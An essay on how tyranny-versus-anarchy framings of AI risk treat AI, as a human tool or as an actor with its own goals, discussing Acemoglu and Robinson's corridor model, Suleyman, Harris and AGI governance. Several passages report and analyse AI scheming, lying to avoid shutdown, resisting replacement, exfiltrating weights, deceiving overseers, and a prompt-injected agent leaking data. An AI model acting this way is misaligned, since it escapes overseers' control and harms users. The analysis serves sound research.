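# How tyranny-versus-anarchy framings of AI risk treat AI: as a human instrument or as an actor with its own goals

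## The two-sided framing, and what it means to call AI an instrument

A two-sided framing of risk places the main dangers in opposite directions, with safety somewhere between them. The tyranny failure is a lasting loss of freedom because one ruler, state or firm holds power that nobody can check. The anarchy failure is catastrophe or lasting disorder because many actors hold destructive power that nobody can restrain. The idea is much older than computing, and political philosophers since Hobbes have argued over how much power a sovereign needs to keep the peace. In recent years writers on technology have used the framing heavily, including in several well-known accounts of what could go wrong with artificial intelligence.

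The two dangers are hard to treat separately because measures against one tend to increase the other. Policing, licensing, secrecy and central control make it less likely that a small group does enormous damage, but they do so by giving somebody more power over everybody else. Open access, decentralisation and limits on government have the opposite effect. A writer who accepts the framing therefore has to find measures that guard against one failure without causing the other, or at least say how much of one danger is worth accepting to reduce the other.

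Writers usually describe tyranny and anarchy as the results of too few or too many people holding the power that AI provides. This is the instrument view, in which AI is a tool and risk comes from the people who build, own and use it. Much AI safety research starts from a different worry, that an AI system might pursue goals nobody gave it. Only some two-sided accounts leave room for that worry.

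### A technology with no plans of its own

Nuclear weapons show the framing most clearly, because nobody thinks they have intentions. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make. He imagines Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finding that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough.

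Szilard would want to keep the discovery quiet, but to persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would lead every dismissed physicist to guess at the reason. Before long, any inventive science student could build a bomb, and nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. Governments would then confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

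This story is mostly about people: who knows the secret, who would use the bomb, and who could stop them. Only two physical facts about the bomb matter, how much it destroys and how easy it is to make. Real-world efforts to control nuclear weapons also focus on people. States guard fissile material and sign treaties with one another, and the uranium has no goals of its own that could undermine these measures.

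### Who uses the framing

Four frameworks of this kind have been especially influential. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where a strong state and a strong society hold each other in check. They call a state that dominates society the Despotic Leviathan and a state too weak to keep order the Absent Leviathan. The Shackled Leviathan, a strong state that society keeps in check, occupies the corridor between them.

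Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning limited policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives. Leaving this condition would require far stronger surveillance and global governance, which could lead to tyranny.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposes defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means speeding up defensive, decentralised and democratic technology ahead of offensive technology. He hopes that people who can protect themselves cheaply will not need an all-powerful protector.

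Glen Weyl, an economist, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, call their programme Plurality. They want technology that helps diverse groups cooperate, and they contrast Plurality with both technocracy and libertarianism.

Others have since used this two-sided framing for AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Michael Bhaskar and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, reached a wider public. Bhaskar and Suleyman ask whether the world can find a "narrow path" between a surveillance state that suppresses risk at the expense of freedom and an eventual catastrophe caused by runaway development. Their answer is containment, which *An excerpt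 from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) defines as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage.

The book does discuss AI autonomy, but in a restricted sense. Its glossary, in the German edition sampled by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, lists autonomy as one of four features that make containment harder, along with asymmetry, very fast evolution and general usefulness. Bhaskar and Suleyman expect systems that will achieve "predetermined goals on their own", which means the systems choose the steps towards a goal someone else has set. One reader complained in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong that Suleyman gives a single sentence to the advice that developers should avoid autonomy and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI).

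Suleyman was blunter in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours from around the book's release. He said the proliferation of power was the primary threat to the nation-state, and authoritarian misuse of centralised power was an equally bad danger. He thought the picture of a model that gets out of its box and deceives people was anthropomorphism and "the wrong metaphor", but that AI with its own agenda would become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years.

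In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone will contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. He calls provable containment and alignment the urgent challenge of the century, and he wants "a subordinate, controllable AI" with real restrictions on its autonomy. He still thinks AI should be an instrument, but he now treats this as something engineers have yet to achieve.

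In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April, the technology critic Tristan Harris (2025) shifts within a few minutes from treating AI as an instrument to treating it as an actor. He plots decentralised AI on one axis ("Let It Rip") and centralised AI on the other ("Lock It Down"). He says the first probably ends in chaos, with scams, deepfakes, hacking and home-made biological weapons, and the second probably ends in dystopia, with unprecedented wealth and power in the hands of a few companies or a state. The narrow path between them matches power with responsibility at every level. He then adds, "But all this assumes that AI's power is controllable," and mentions models that lie and scheme when told they will be shut down, cheat when about to lose a game, and try to modify their own code to get more running time.

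Harris gives no test conditions, which would not suit a TED talk. His remedies are more telling about how he treats AI autonomy. He suggests product liability and limits on manipulative AI companions for children to prevent chaos, and campaigns against pervasive surveillance and protection for whistleblowers to prevent dystopia. He lists loss of control as a pitfall, but beyond a general plea for restraint, he proposes no measure aimed specifically at it.

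### Tool, hazard and actor

AI can play at least three roles in an explanation of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a clear example of each, because it sorts dangers by which party, if any, has bad intent.

AI is an instrument when it does what its user wants, so the user's motives explain the harm or benefit. The standard example is a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.

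AI is a hazard when it causes harm that nobody intended, as a faulty reactor might, and does not itself count as an actor. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. This category also includes what Suleyman calls "revenge effects", such as the damage to the ozone layer that the makers of refrigerators did not intend.

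AI is an actor when its own goals and choices help explain what happens. In Shah and colleagues' example, a system gives its human overseers confident answers that withstand their scrutiny, even though it "knows" the answers are wrong.

One system can fill several of these roles, even in a single episode. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also set aside structural risks, a large class of harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

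How a case is classified also depends on the criterion used. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people behind them, sorts harm by the operator's intent alone. A malicious operator deploys an agent to do harm, while any harm under a benign operator counts as unintentional, even if the agent adopts a harmful intermediate objective. This is a sensible choice for a paper about finding the owner, but it means AI can be classified only as a tool or a hazard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead sorts harm by who or what bears primary responsibility and includes "AI systems themselves" as an option, so an AI that adopted the same harmful objective could count as an actor.

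This distinction has practical consequences because a hazard does not respond to the precautions people take against it, while a misaligned AI system could. For mistakes like the power-grid example, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and restricted access. They also warn against using the monitor's findings to train the system, since it could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

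### Three grades of departure from instructions

An AI can do something it was not supposed to do in very different ways. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. If the agent misreads the data and sends discounts to people who weren't thinking of leaving, it has malfunctioned. If it reduces churn by making the cancellation page unreachable, it has succeeded by the company's own measure but used unauthorised means, ones the company would reject. If it works to keep itself from being replaced, and continues even when this does nothing to reduce churn, it is pursuing an unassigned goal, one that nobody gave it. From here on, "misaligned AI" refers to AI that uses unauthorised means or pursues unassigned goals, not to AI that merely malfunctions.

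*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists two of the ways such departures arise. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its author did not intend, typically by unauthorised means. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in new situations, so it can end up with an unassigned goal.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI is using unauthorised means to do its assigned task or pursuing a goal nobody assigned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains why with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain things, above all power and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. An agent assigned to reduce churn can't do so once it has been switched off, so it might resist replacement just as a means to that task. A single incident seldom settles whether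 the agent has a goal of its own, but it helps to check whether the behaviour stops once it no longer serves the task.

None of the three grades requires consciousness. Each is a relation between what people authorised and what the system did, and an observer can check it from the instructions, the system's behaviour and how that behaviour changes with circumstances. "Goal" here means an outcome toward which a system steers, finding another route if the first is blocked. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that even current AI systems have goals in some sense. For readers who disagree, they stipulate that the future systems they discuss are goal-directed agents, and they point to the strong incentives to build such agents. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that the AI causes "knowingly",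 but they use the word broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias picked up in training.

Two-sided accounts already rely on this loose sense of agency. Bostrom counts states as well as individuals among his actors, and people say that a state wants territory without asking whether it is conscious. A sceptic can answer that "the state wants" is shorthand for what its officials want, and that a model has no officials. That is a fair reason to be careful about what sort of goal an AI system has, but it doesn't show that the system must be conscious to count as an actor.

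### Three questions for each framework

One way to see how a framing treats AI is to check which actors it lists. In the story of the easy bomb, the actors range from physicists to governments and extortionists, and the list is complete. When the subject is AI, a list that omits AI is harder to interpret. The writer may have considered whether AI could be an actor and rejected the idea, or may have been writing about something else, as Acemoglu and Robinson mostly were.

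An AI's departure from its owner's instructions does not settle whose motives explain the harm it causes. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a browsing agent that reads a hostile instruction planted on a web page and begins sending data to an attacker. The agent has stopped serving its owner, but the motive is still human because the agent has become the attacker's tool. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that the question of motives is fundamental. He argues that what matters is the power superintelligent machines would confer, whether it is wielded by people or by machines that have escaped control. This argument is persuasive about the size of the danger but less so about remedies, since laws and treaties that deter people need not deter a machine.

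Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that nobody can use AGI to set up a dictatorship unless it is sufficiently aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its operators want. Remedies that rely on AI also need it to obey, whether a government hands surveillance to AI systems to prevent anarchy or a community uses AI to defend its networks. If the systems do not obey, these remedies can fail even when everyone involved means well.

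## Acemoglu and Robinson: liberty as a balance between state and society

*The Narrow Corridor* is about where political liberty comes from. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, follow John Locke in arguing that liberty starts with freedom from violence, intimidation and other demeaning treatment. The corridor is the balance between state and society that secures this freedom. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says he does not think clever institutional design can guarantee liberty. People win and keep it by mobilising and setting limits on their rulers. The historian Joel Mokyr, praising the book, described liberty as "wedged uneasily between tyranny and anarchy".

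### Four kinds of Leviathan

Acemoglu summarises the theory in the Atlantic Council's *Creating another wave of democracy* (2024). It places countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, live by their own norms and take part in politics even when the state tries to stop them. The vertical axis is the power of the state, which includes the capacity of its institutions and the power of the elites who control them. A country's history is a path across this map, and its position at any moment affects where it goes next.

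Under a Despotic Leviathan, named after Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, society tends to weaken further. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is China. It had city-states almost 3,000 years ago, and one political adviser of the time wrote that the people were "masters of the deities". By the fourth century BCE, its rulers were building the far more powerful state that became the Qin empire. Acemoglu thinks the long despotism that followed makes a smooth transition to democracy unlikely.

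Under an Absent Leviathan, society has strong traditions but the state keeps weakening, so no courts or regulators protect people from predation. This only roughly matches the anarchy failure, because a society without a state may be fairly peaceful. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a "cage of norms", in which communities prevent violence through customs so restrictive that people are still not free.

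A Paper Leviathan has a constitution and formal institutions but can't enforce its authority. It has no region of its own on the map. Songhori (2026) explains in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* that Paper and Absent Leviathans are both weak states, but only a Paper Leviathan has the outward forms of a state. Songhori gives Lebanon as an example of a Paper Leviathan and Somalia as an example of an Absent one.

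In the corridor, under a Shackled Leviathan, the state and society can both gain power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. When the state acquires new powers, perhaps to deal with an emergency, society organises to keep control of it. They also cooperate. People who are confident that an upstart politician can't seize the public budget or misuse official records will let the state collect more taxes and information. That confidence is easy to lose, and the competition can turn into a fight in which one side gains only what the other loses.

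Parts of Europe reached the entrance to the corridor around 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with the assemblies of the Germanic tribes. Magna Carta came 700 years later. Countries can leave the corridor and return. Germany left it under the Nazis and returned after the war.

The book contains no plotted paths because the power of a society is hard to quantify. Songhori asked four language models to score twelve countries decade by decade, and the scores placed most countries roughly where the theory does. But changes in the scores for state power were almost uncorrelated with changes in an expert index, perhaps because that index measures only control of territory. The models' training data probably included the expert ratings and presumably the book, so the exercise illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

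### The contest as a mathematical model

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) model the theory as a game between the elite, which controls the state, and society, which is everyone else, in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, later revised as *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022). The model's "inclusive state" corresponds to a Shackled Leviathan, and its "weak state" to an Absent one.

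The state's capacity is *s* and society's capacity is *x*, both between 0 and 1. Each side chooses how much to invest in its capacity, which otherwise wears away at a constant rate *δ*. The two sides compete for the country's income, which the basic model fixes at 1. The elite wins if *s* is at least *x* + *σ*, where *σ* is a random number representing luck. If *H* is the probability distribution of *σ*, the elite wins with probability *H*(*s* − *x*) and society with probability *H*(*x* − *s*).

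The model's results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that small amounts of luck are more likely than large ones, so the density of *σ*, written *h*, peaks at zero. Extra capacity therefore matters most when the sides are evenly matched, just as extra training matters most to a runner in a close race. The second is that building capacity takes more resources when a side's existing capacity is below some threshold *γ*. A state can't collect much tax until it has trained, paid and stationed its collectors, and people can't organise a national protest until they have associations to do it.

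Putting these together, society's capacity grows when

*h*(*x* − *s*) > *c*′(*δ*) + max{0, *γ* − *x*}.

The left side is how much a little extra capacity improves society's chance of winning. On the right, *c*′(*δ*) is the marginal cost of investing just enough to offset depreciation, and the last term is the added cost when capacity is below the threshold. The condition for the state is the same with *s* and *x* swapped, although its costs and threshold can differ.

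As an example with invented numbers, suppose extra capacity is worth 1 minus the gap between the two sides, upkeep is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.4. If the state starts at 0.5 and society at 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and extra capacity is worth 0.6 to either side. That exceeds the state's upkeep of 0.5, but society is 0.3 below the threshold, which raises its upkeep to 0.8. Society stops investing and falls to zero, and the state settles at 0.5, where the value of extra capacity equals its upkeep.

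If society had started at 0.3, the gap would have been 0.2 and extra capacity would have been worth 0.8. That is more than society's cost of 0.6, so both sides would have kept growing to the maximum of 1. The state would have ended up twice as strong because society started out stronger.

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that the general model has three stable outcomes. Either the state and society both reach full capacity, or one of them falls to zero while the other stops short of full capacity. The outcome depends on where a country starts. In the model, inclusive states end up with more capacity than despotic ones because a ruler with no serious opponent has little reason to keep building it. This contradicts an older view, associated with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, that strong states arise when one group dominates the rest.

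In the model, the three outcomes depend on how far ahead the players look. In the basic version, each generation ignores the future. The same three outcomes remain when the players care about the future but are impatient enough. When they are patient enough, every starting point leads to the inclusive state rather than to despotism or a weak state.

The model also implies that the same event can have opposite effects in different countries. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of a change in military technology that strengthens the state. This could move a country with a weak state into the corridor, or push a country already in the corridor into despotism.

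### How Prussia became despotic

Prussia merged by marriage with Brandenburg, part of the Holy Roman Empire, in 1618. Acemoglu and Robinson think it plausible that Prussia was then in or near the corridor. Taxes required the consent of its representative assemblies, the Estates, which had their own militias. The Thirty Years' War then devastated the country, and Brandenburg may have lost half its population.

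Frederick William, who became ruler in 1640, needed money for a better army. In 1653 he persuaded the Brandenburg Estates to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years and to let him collect the money himself, which allowed him to start building a bureaucracy. In return, he exempted the nobles from tax. He soon began taxing without consent. In 1655 he set up a war commissariat to handle taxes and military organisation, and he took away the Estates' militias. Leading opponents faced intimidation or arrest, and by 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. By 1733 the state had divided the country into districts of 5,000 households, each supplying recruits to its own regiment.

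In Switzerland, war had the opposite effect. The cantons had assemblies and a tradition of swearing oaths to one another, and the threat from the Habsburgs pushed them into a confederation that none of them could dominate. Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually, but its clans were too strong for any ruler to build a state. Several clans revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a member of one of them assassinated him in 1860.

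This history fits the model well, but it is weak evidence for it. Acemoglu and Robinson put Prussia's tax revenue in 1860 at 5% of national income and estimate Switzerland's at about 10%. The Swiss central government collected only around 1.8%, and they have no figures for the cantons in that period, so they infer the rest partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018. Hindsight is also a risk, because nobody can measure exactly where the edge of the corridor lay in 1640. The model does make some testable predictions. For example, if two countries have equally strong societies and the same shock strengthens both states, the country whose state was already stronger is more likely to become despotic.

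### AI as a technology with a direction

The formal model does not mention AI, but it allows for technologies that strengthen either the state or society. Acemoglu treats AI in much this way in his Atlantic Council foreword. He writes that governments in China, Russia and Iran use AI for surveillance and that demand for Chinese surveillance technology is growing abroad, which helps Despotic Leviathans stay in power.

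AI also weakens societies that are still in the corridor. Social media algorithms spread misinformation and deepen partisanship, making it harder for people to act together. Automation weakens these societies more slowly. Acemoglu and co-authors found that living in a democracy makes people support democracy only if it delivers things like growth, public services and low inequality. If AI replaces workers and the gains go to a small elite, support for democratic institutions will fall, and so will the trust that allows state and society to cooperate.

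Acemoglu thinks none of this is inevitable, because people choose what kind of AI to build. He develops this idea with the economist Simon Johnson in *Power and Progress* (2023). His *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee (Acemoglu, 2023) draws on the book's account of the Industrial Revolution. For roughly its first hundred years, British workers faced stagnant incomes, longer hours and worse health, partly because employers used new machines to automate work and control workers. Conditions improved after 1850, when technology began to make workers more productive and give them new tasks. Acemoglu attributes the change to politics as well as engineering, since workers gained the vote and the right to form trade unions.

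Acemoglu thinks computers have repeated the earlier, worse part of this history. He estimates that automation accounts for half to three quarters of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980. He wants AI to be "pro-worker" and "pro-citizen" instead. A pro-worker tool might help an electrician diagnose a rare fault by drawing on records of similar cases. A pro-citizen tool would inform people and help them deliberate without manipulating them. MIT News' *What if we've been thinking about artificial intelligence the wrong way?* describes a talk in which he said the aim should be to make machines more useful to people, not to make them intelligent for its own sake.

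The testimony includes specific proposals:

- The government would fund research into AI that complements workers, perhaps through a new agency modelled on the National Institutes of Health.
- It would tax labour and equipment more equally. By Acemoglu's figures, the tax burden on labour is 25–30%, against about 5% on investment in equipment and computers.
- People would own their data, and companies would pay a tax on digital advertising.
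- Regulators would limit surveillance and use antitrust law to reduce the dominance of the largest firms.

Acemoglu's theory of the state covers both tyranny and anarchy, but his worries about AI are mostly about concentration. He fears that a few companies will control the most capable models and an unprecedented amount of personal information. He thinks open-source models and many small providers would at least prevent a monopoly, though they would not solve the other problems. He mentions extremists who used radio and print to attack democracies between the wars, including the Nazi Party in Weimar Germany, but in his testimony he gives little attention to the danger that widely available AI could lead to anarchy.

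Acemoglu's more recent work still emphasizes choice. *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026) argues that liberal democracy rested on a promise of shared prosperity, which broke down in the move to a postindustrial economy. In an interview titled *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that "we need to redirect AI" and that liberal democracy could not survive if AI left 50, 60 or 70% of people jobless and without dignity at work.

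### Why Acemoglu discounts AI with goals of its own

Acemoglu thinks the possibility that AI itself could become dangerous gets too much attention. One reason was that he did not believe AGI was feasible within the next several decades, as he told the Senate in 2023. In an earlier article, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he wrote that AI did nothing close to true reasoning.

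He has since changed his mind about at least some of this. In the 2026 interview he says you must have your head in the sand to think current AI is a "stochastic parrot", a system that merely produces plausible-sounding text. He praises its progress in coding and mathematical proofs but thinks it still needs a lot of "babysitting". He does not discuss whether more capable systems might have goals of their own.

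But his argument never depended entirely on the forecast. In the testimony he sets aside whether AGI is feasible and argues that pursuing general intelligence distracts developers from building useful tools. Acemoglu (2024), in *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, argues that the more people discuss how a superintelligent AI might act, the more the public will think it is imminent. He expects investors will then invest heavily in the industry and technology executives will get "another free pass". On this view, warnings about AI's intentions can strengthen the companies whose power Acemoglu wants to limit.

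He also objects to describing AI as if it were a person. MIT's *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), a notice of the same article, summarises his alternative as asking who has power and control over the technology. This is a serious objection even if AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not intend. Somebody decided to train the system, connect it to the internet and give it access to other people's data, and that person escapes responsibility if the public blames the machine. Holding companies to account could also reduce the danger from misaligned AI, because a company that has to answer to courts, regulators and its own workers might be less willing to release a system it can't control.

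In a column that MIT News excerpted, Acemoglu calls AI one of the gravest threats humanity has ever faced. He writes that the risk is "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines will rule over people. He is more worried about a nearer danger, that AI will undermine people's ability to learn, experiment, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do.

The best-known reply is by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Acemoglu's earlier article listed harms that AI was already causing and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander compares this to arguing that climate change can't cause famine in 2100 because it is causing hurricanes now. He is right that present harms are no evidence against future ones, but he does not answer Acemoglu's claim about the effects of the debate itself, which could be true even if superintelligence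 were a real danger. Whether it is true is an empirical question, since talk of superintelligence might attract investors but might also lead governments to regulate AI companies more strictly.

People can choose to build a technology without choosing everything it will do, which also complicates the idea that they choose the direction of AI. In Acemoglu's own account of social media, platforms wanted users to spend more time on their sites, and their algorithms achieved this by showing people material that provoked envy or outrage. The companies presumably did not set out to damage teenagers' mental health or polarise politics. Acemoglu could answer that the companies kept using the algorithms because they were profitable, so human motives still explain why the harm continued. But that answer works less well for an AI that conceals what it is doing or resists being replaced, because it assumes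 that a company can see the harm and switch the system off.

### A theory about people

Both players in the model are groups of humans, but this is not a claim about AI. Acemoglu and Robinson wanted to explain why countries like Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro developed so differently, and machines were not actors in that history. They also simplified the human groups heavily, and acknowledge that the model leaves out conflicts within the elite, such as those between monarchs and lords, and differences of income and identity within society.

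The model also leaves out the possibility that soldiers and tax collectors might pursue goals of their own. It treats them only as additions to the elite's capacity, so the army could never take over the state. Because the model doesn't allow for disobedient soldiers, its lack of disobedient machines is not evidence of what Acemoglu and Robinson think about AI.

Acemoglu does make claims about AI in his articles and testimony. When he explains the harm it causes, the motives he describes are those of autocrats who want control and companies that want profit. In *World must carefully consider AI’s purpose*, a column on Pope Leo's call for a debate about AI, he writes that the few people releasing this technology have an "ideology of control (over humanity)". Some of the harms he describes are unintended, as with social media, so AI can be a hazard as well as a tool, but he doesn't treat it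 as an actor.

The mathematics does not require players to be human, so someone could add an AI system that builds up its own capacity and competes for resources. That would be a new model, because the proof of three stable outcomes covers only two players and would not show whether a balance among three players could last. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* takes a less drastic approach and asks how AGI would affect the existing balance between state and society.

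Most of Acemoglu's remedies would work whether or not AI systems obey their owners, since taxes, antitrust law and data rights act on companies. The corridor is more vulnerable to disobedient AI. Its safeguards assume that officials control the state's power, so that voters, courts and strikers can restrain that power by restraining officials. If a government relied on AI systems that no longer followed its orders, removing the officials would not necessarily stop the systems. Acemoglu's preference for useful tools over general intelligence offers some protection, although he argues for it on other grounds. A program that advises an electrician has far less opportunity to pursue its own goals than an autonomous agent that runs a government department.

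## Applying the corridor to artificial general intelligence

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a new technology can strengthen the state, society or both. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier ask how AGI would affect the balance between them. Bullock studies public administration, Hammond is chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, and Krier works at Google DeepMind. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they advise governments to prepare for something close to it within a decade.

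Earlier technologies also shifted the balance of power between rulers and the people they ruled. The printing press made it easier to keep records, which helped rulers centralise power. Factories later helped the ruled. Bullock, Hammond and Krier cite an argument by Van Noort that when more people work in manufacturing, mass protest becomes both more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining. The internet has since made it easier to organise against governments, from Arab dictatorships to Western democracies.

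### Two ways out of the corridor

AGI could push a country towards the Despotic Leviathan by making surveillance cheap. Police now look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI system could watch every camera all the time. The state could then punish minor offences that it used to overlook.

In 2022 the US road safety regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it performed rolling stops, slowing down at junctions without quite stopping. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it regularly when a junction is empty. Police can use discretion with human drivers, but the regulator could see everything the software did and required it to comply perfectly. Bullock, Hammond and Krier think the same standard would seem draconian if a government applied it to people.

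AGI could also push a country towards the Absent Leviathan if individuals and companies adopt it faster than the government does. People could use it to design financial structures or fake identities that no inspector can see through. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government agency could monitor. Companies made up of thousands of agents could outcompete older institutions, and insurgents could use the same tools to coordinate attacks. The state would still exist but lose its legitimacy and much of its ability to govern.

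Technology can strengthen and weaken state control at the same time. Electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries like India, while cryptocurrencies created new ways to launder money. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a summary for a wider audience, Bullock argues that if governments adopt AI too slowly, criminals will outmaneuver them, and if they adopt it too quickly and without safeguards, they may use it for surveillance. Both scenarios treat AI as a human instrument whose danger depends on who controls it.

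### Officials, agencies and voters

Much of *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* is about what happens inside government. A few years ago, when AI was narrower, scholars of administration advised letting a system decide alone only in simple, repetitive cases. With AGI, letting the system decide would become the default, because it could be cheaper and faster than a human official and make better decisions. Bullock and his co-authors call such a system an artificial bureaucrat.

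They give tax audits as an example of what could improve. The US tax authority's automated system often selects people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to process. These audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. A more capable system could take people's circumstances into account and also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

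Nobody can punish an AI the way they punish a corrupt official, so it's unclear how accountability would work. If many agencies relied on one model, it could make the same harmful decision in all of them. Human officials also bring loyalties to their work, and Bullock and his co-authors are unsure whether AI agents would reliably share them.

A government might also fill its existing offices with AI agents, or replace an agency with one vast system that copies itself for each task. Bullock and his co-authors hope this would reduce principal-agent problems, the difficulties of getting subordinates to do what their superiors want. But they think centralisation may be the most important danger. If AGI is controllable and nobody deliberately builds in wider participation, a very small number of people could end up making the decisions.

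Voters might use "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that express their preferences. Bullock and his co-authors think a twin that represented someone accurately 99% of the time could reasonably stand in when that person lacked the time or knowledge to take part. Elected representatives might then spend their time overseeing the AI system. The worries are that the twins may be inaccurate, that the system may not do what people want, and that citizens may lose some dignity by handing over their part in democracy.

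### An actor without a place on the map

Bullock, Hammond and Krier treat AI as a tool for most of their argument. They write that the outcome "will depend on who uses the technology, and how they use it". They also warn that even if AGI is aligned and under control, its "masters" can use it to destroy freedom.

Their discussion of agencies also treats AI as a hazard and as an actor. It is a hazard when agents work so fast, or on such a scale, that people notice a failure only after it has done serious damage. It is an actor when AGI systems develop instrumental goals that conflict with public welfare, or manipulate the machinery of government to preserve and extend their own influence. The artificial bureaucrat of uncertain loyalty is close to being an actor too, because loyalty is a concern only if the official could serve some other end. On voting, they worry that unaligned AGI would make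 democratic input "manipulable", but they don't specify who would manipulate it.

The paper considers misaligned AI but never works out where it belongs in the corridor. When it returns to the theory at the end, it describes AGI as a threat to liberty because it could make the state too strong or too weak. An AI system that took over a ministry for its own purposes would look like despotism from the outside, but removing the minister would not end it.

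Bullock and his co-authors propose remedies mostly for dangers that come from people. Privacy technology limits surveillance, antitrust law limits companies, and new forms of participation strengthen society. They also recommend human oversight and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. Both would help against an AI system pursuing its own goals, but they recommend them mainly to keep government transparent and accountable.

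They hope AI will reduce principal-agent problems, but this also depends on the AI being obedient. Disobedient AI could make these problems much worse, because ten thousand copies of one model might all disobey in the same way at the same time, which human officials rarely do.

### Hammond's route through anarchy

Hammond had already applied the corridor to AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series. The first essay compares AI to cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could respond by getting used to nudity, lining their homes and underwear with lead, or setting up an enforcement system to control the glasses. The glasses have no goals, so the analogy treats AI purely as an instrument. Hammond thinks AI puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between state collapse and an "AI Leviathan" that keeps order through mass surveillance.

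In the second essay, Hammond criticises AI safety for focusing on what AI will do directly and neglecting its effects on institutions. People who worried about internet safety in the early 2000s discussed identity theft and child exploitation, but the internet's effects on politics turned out to be much larger. He expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, partly because companies will adopt it faster and partly because constitutions restrain governments more than companies. For example, if AI could detect lies from a person's face, the Fifth Amendment would still protect suspects from the police, but employers could secretly record their staff, and the law against compulsory lie detector tests would be impossible to enforce.

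The third essay imagines what happens if the US government barely changes. Hammond takes ride-sharing as his precedent. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms. In his scenario, something similar happens to courts, schools and food inspection in the 2030s. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. After 2040, cities become company towns with checkpoints, and militias roam the countryside.

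AI causes little trouble of its own for most of this period. A few weakly agentic systems leak onto the internet in the mid-2020s and infect computers, but Hammond then stipulates that alignment "turns out to get easier with scale". The scenario ends around 2045, when engineers in a private city finish training a superintelligence. They know the danger but badly want to turn it on, and no government is strong enough to stop them.

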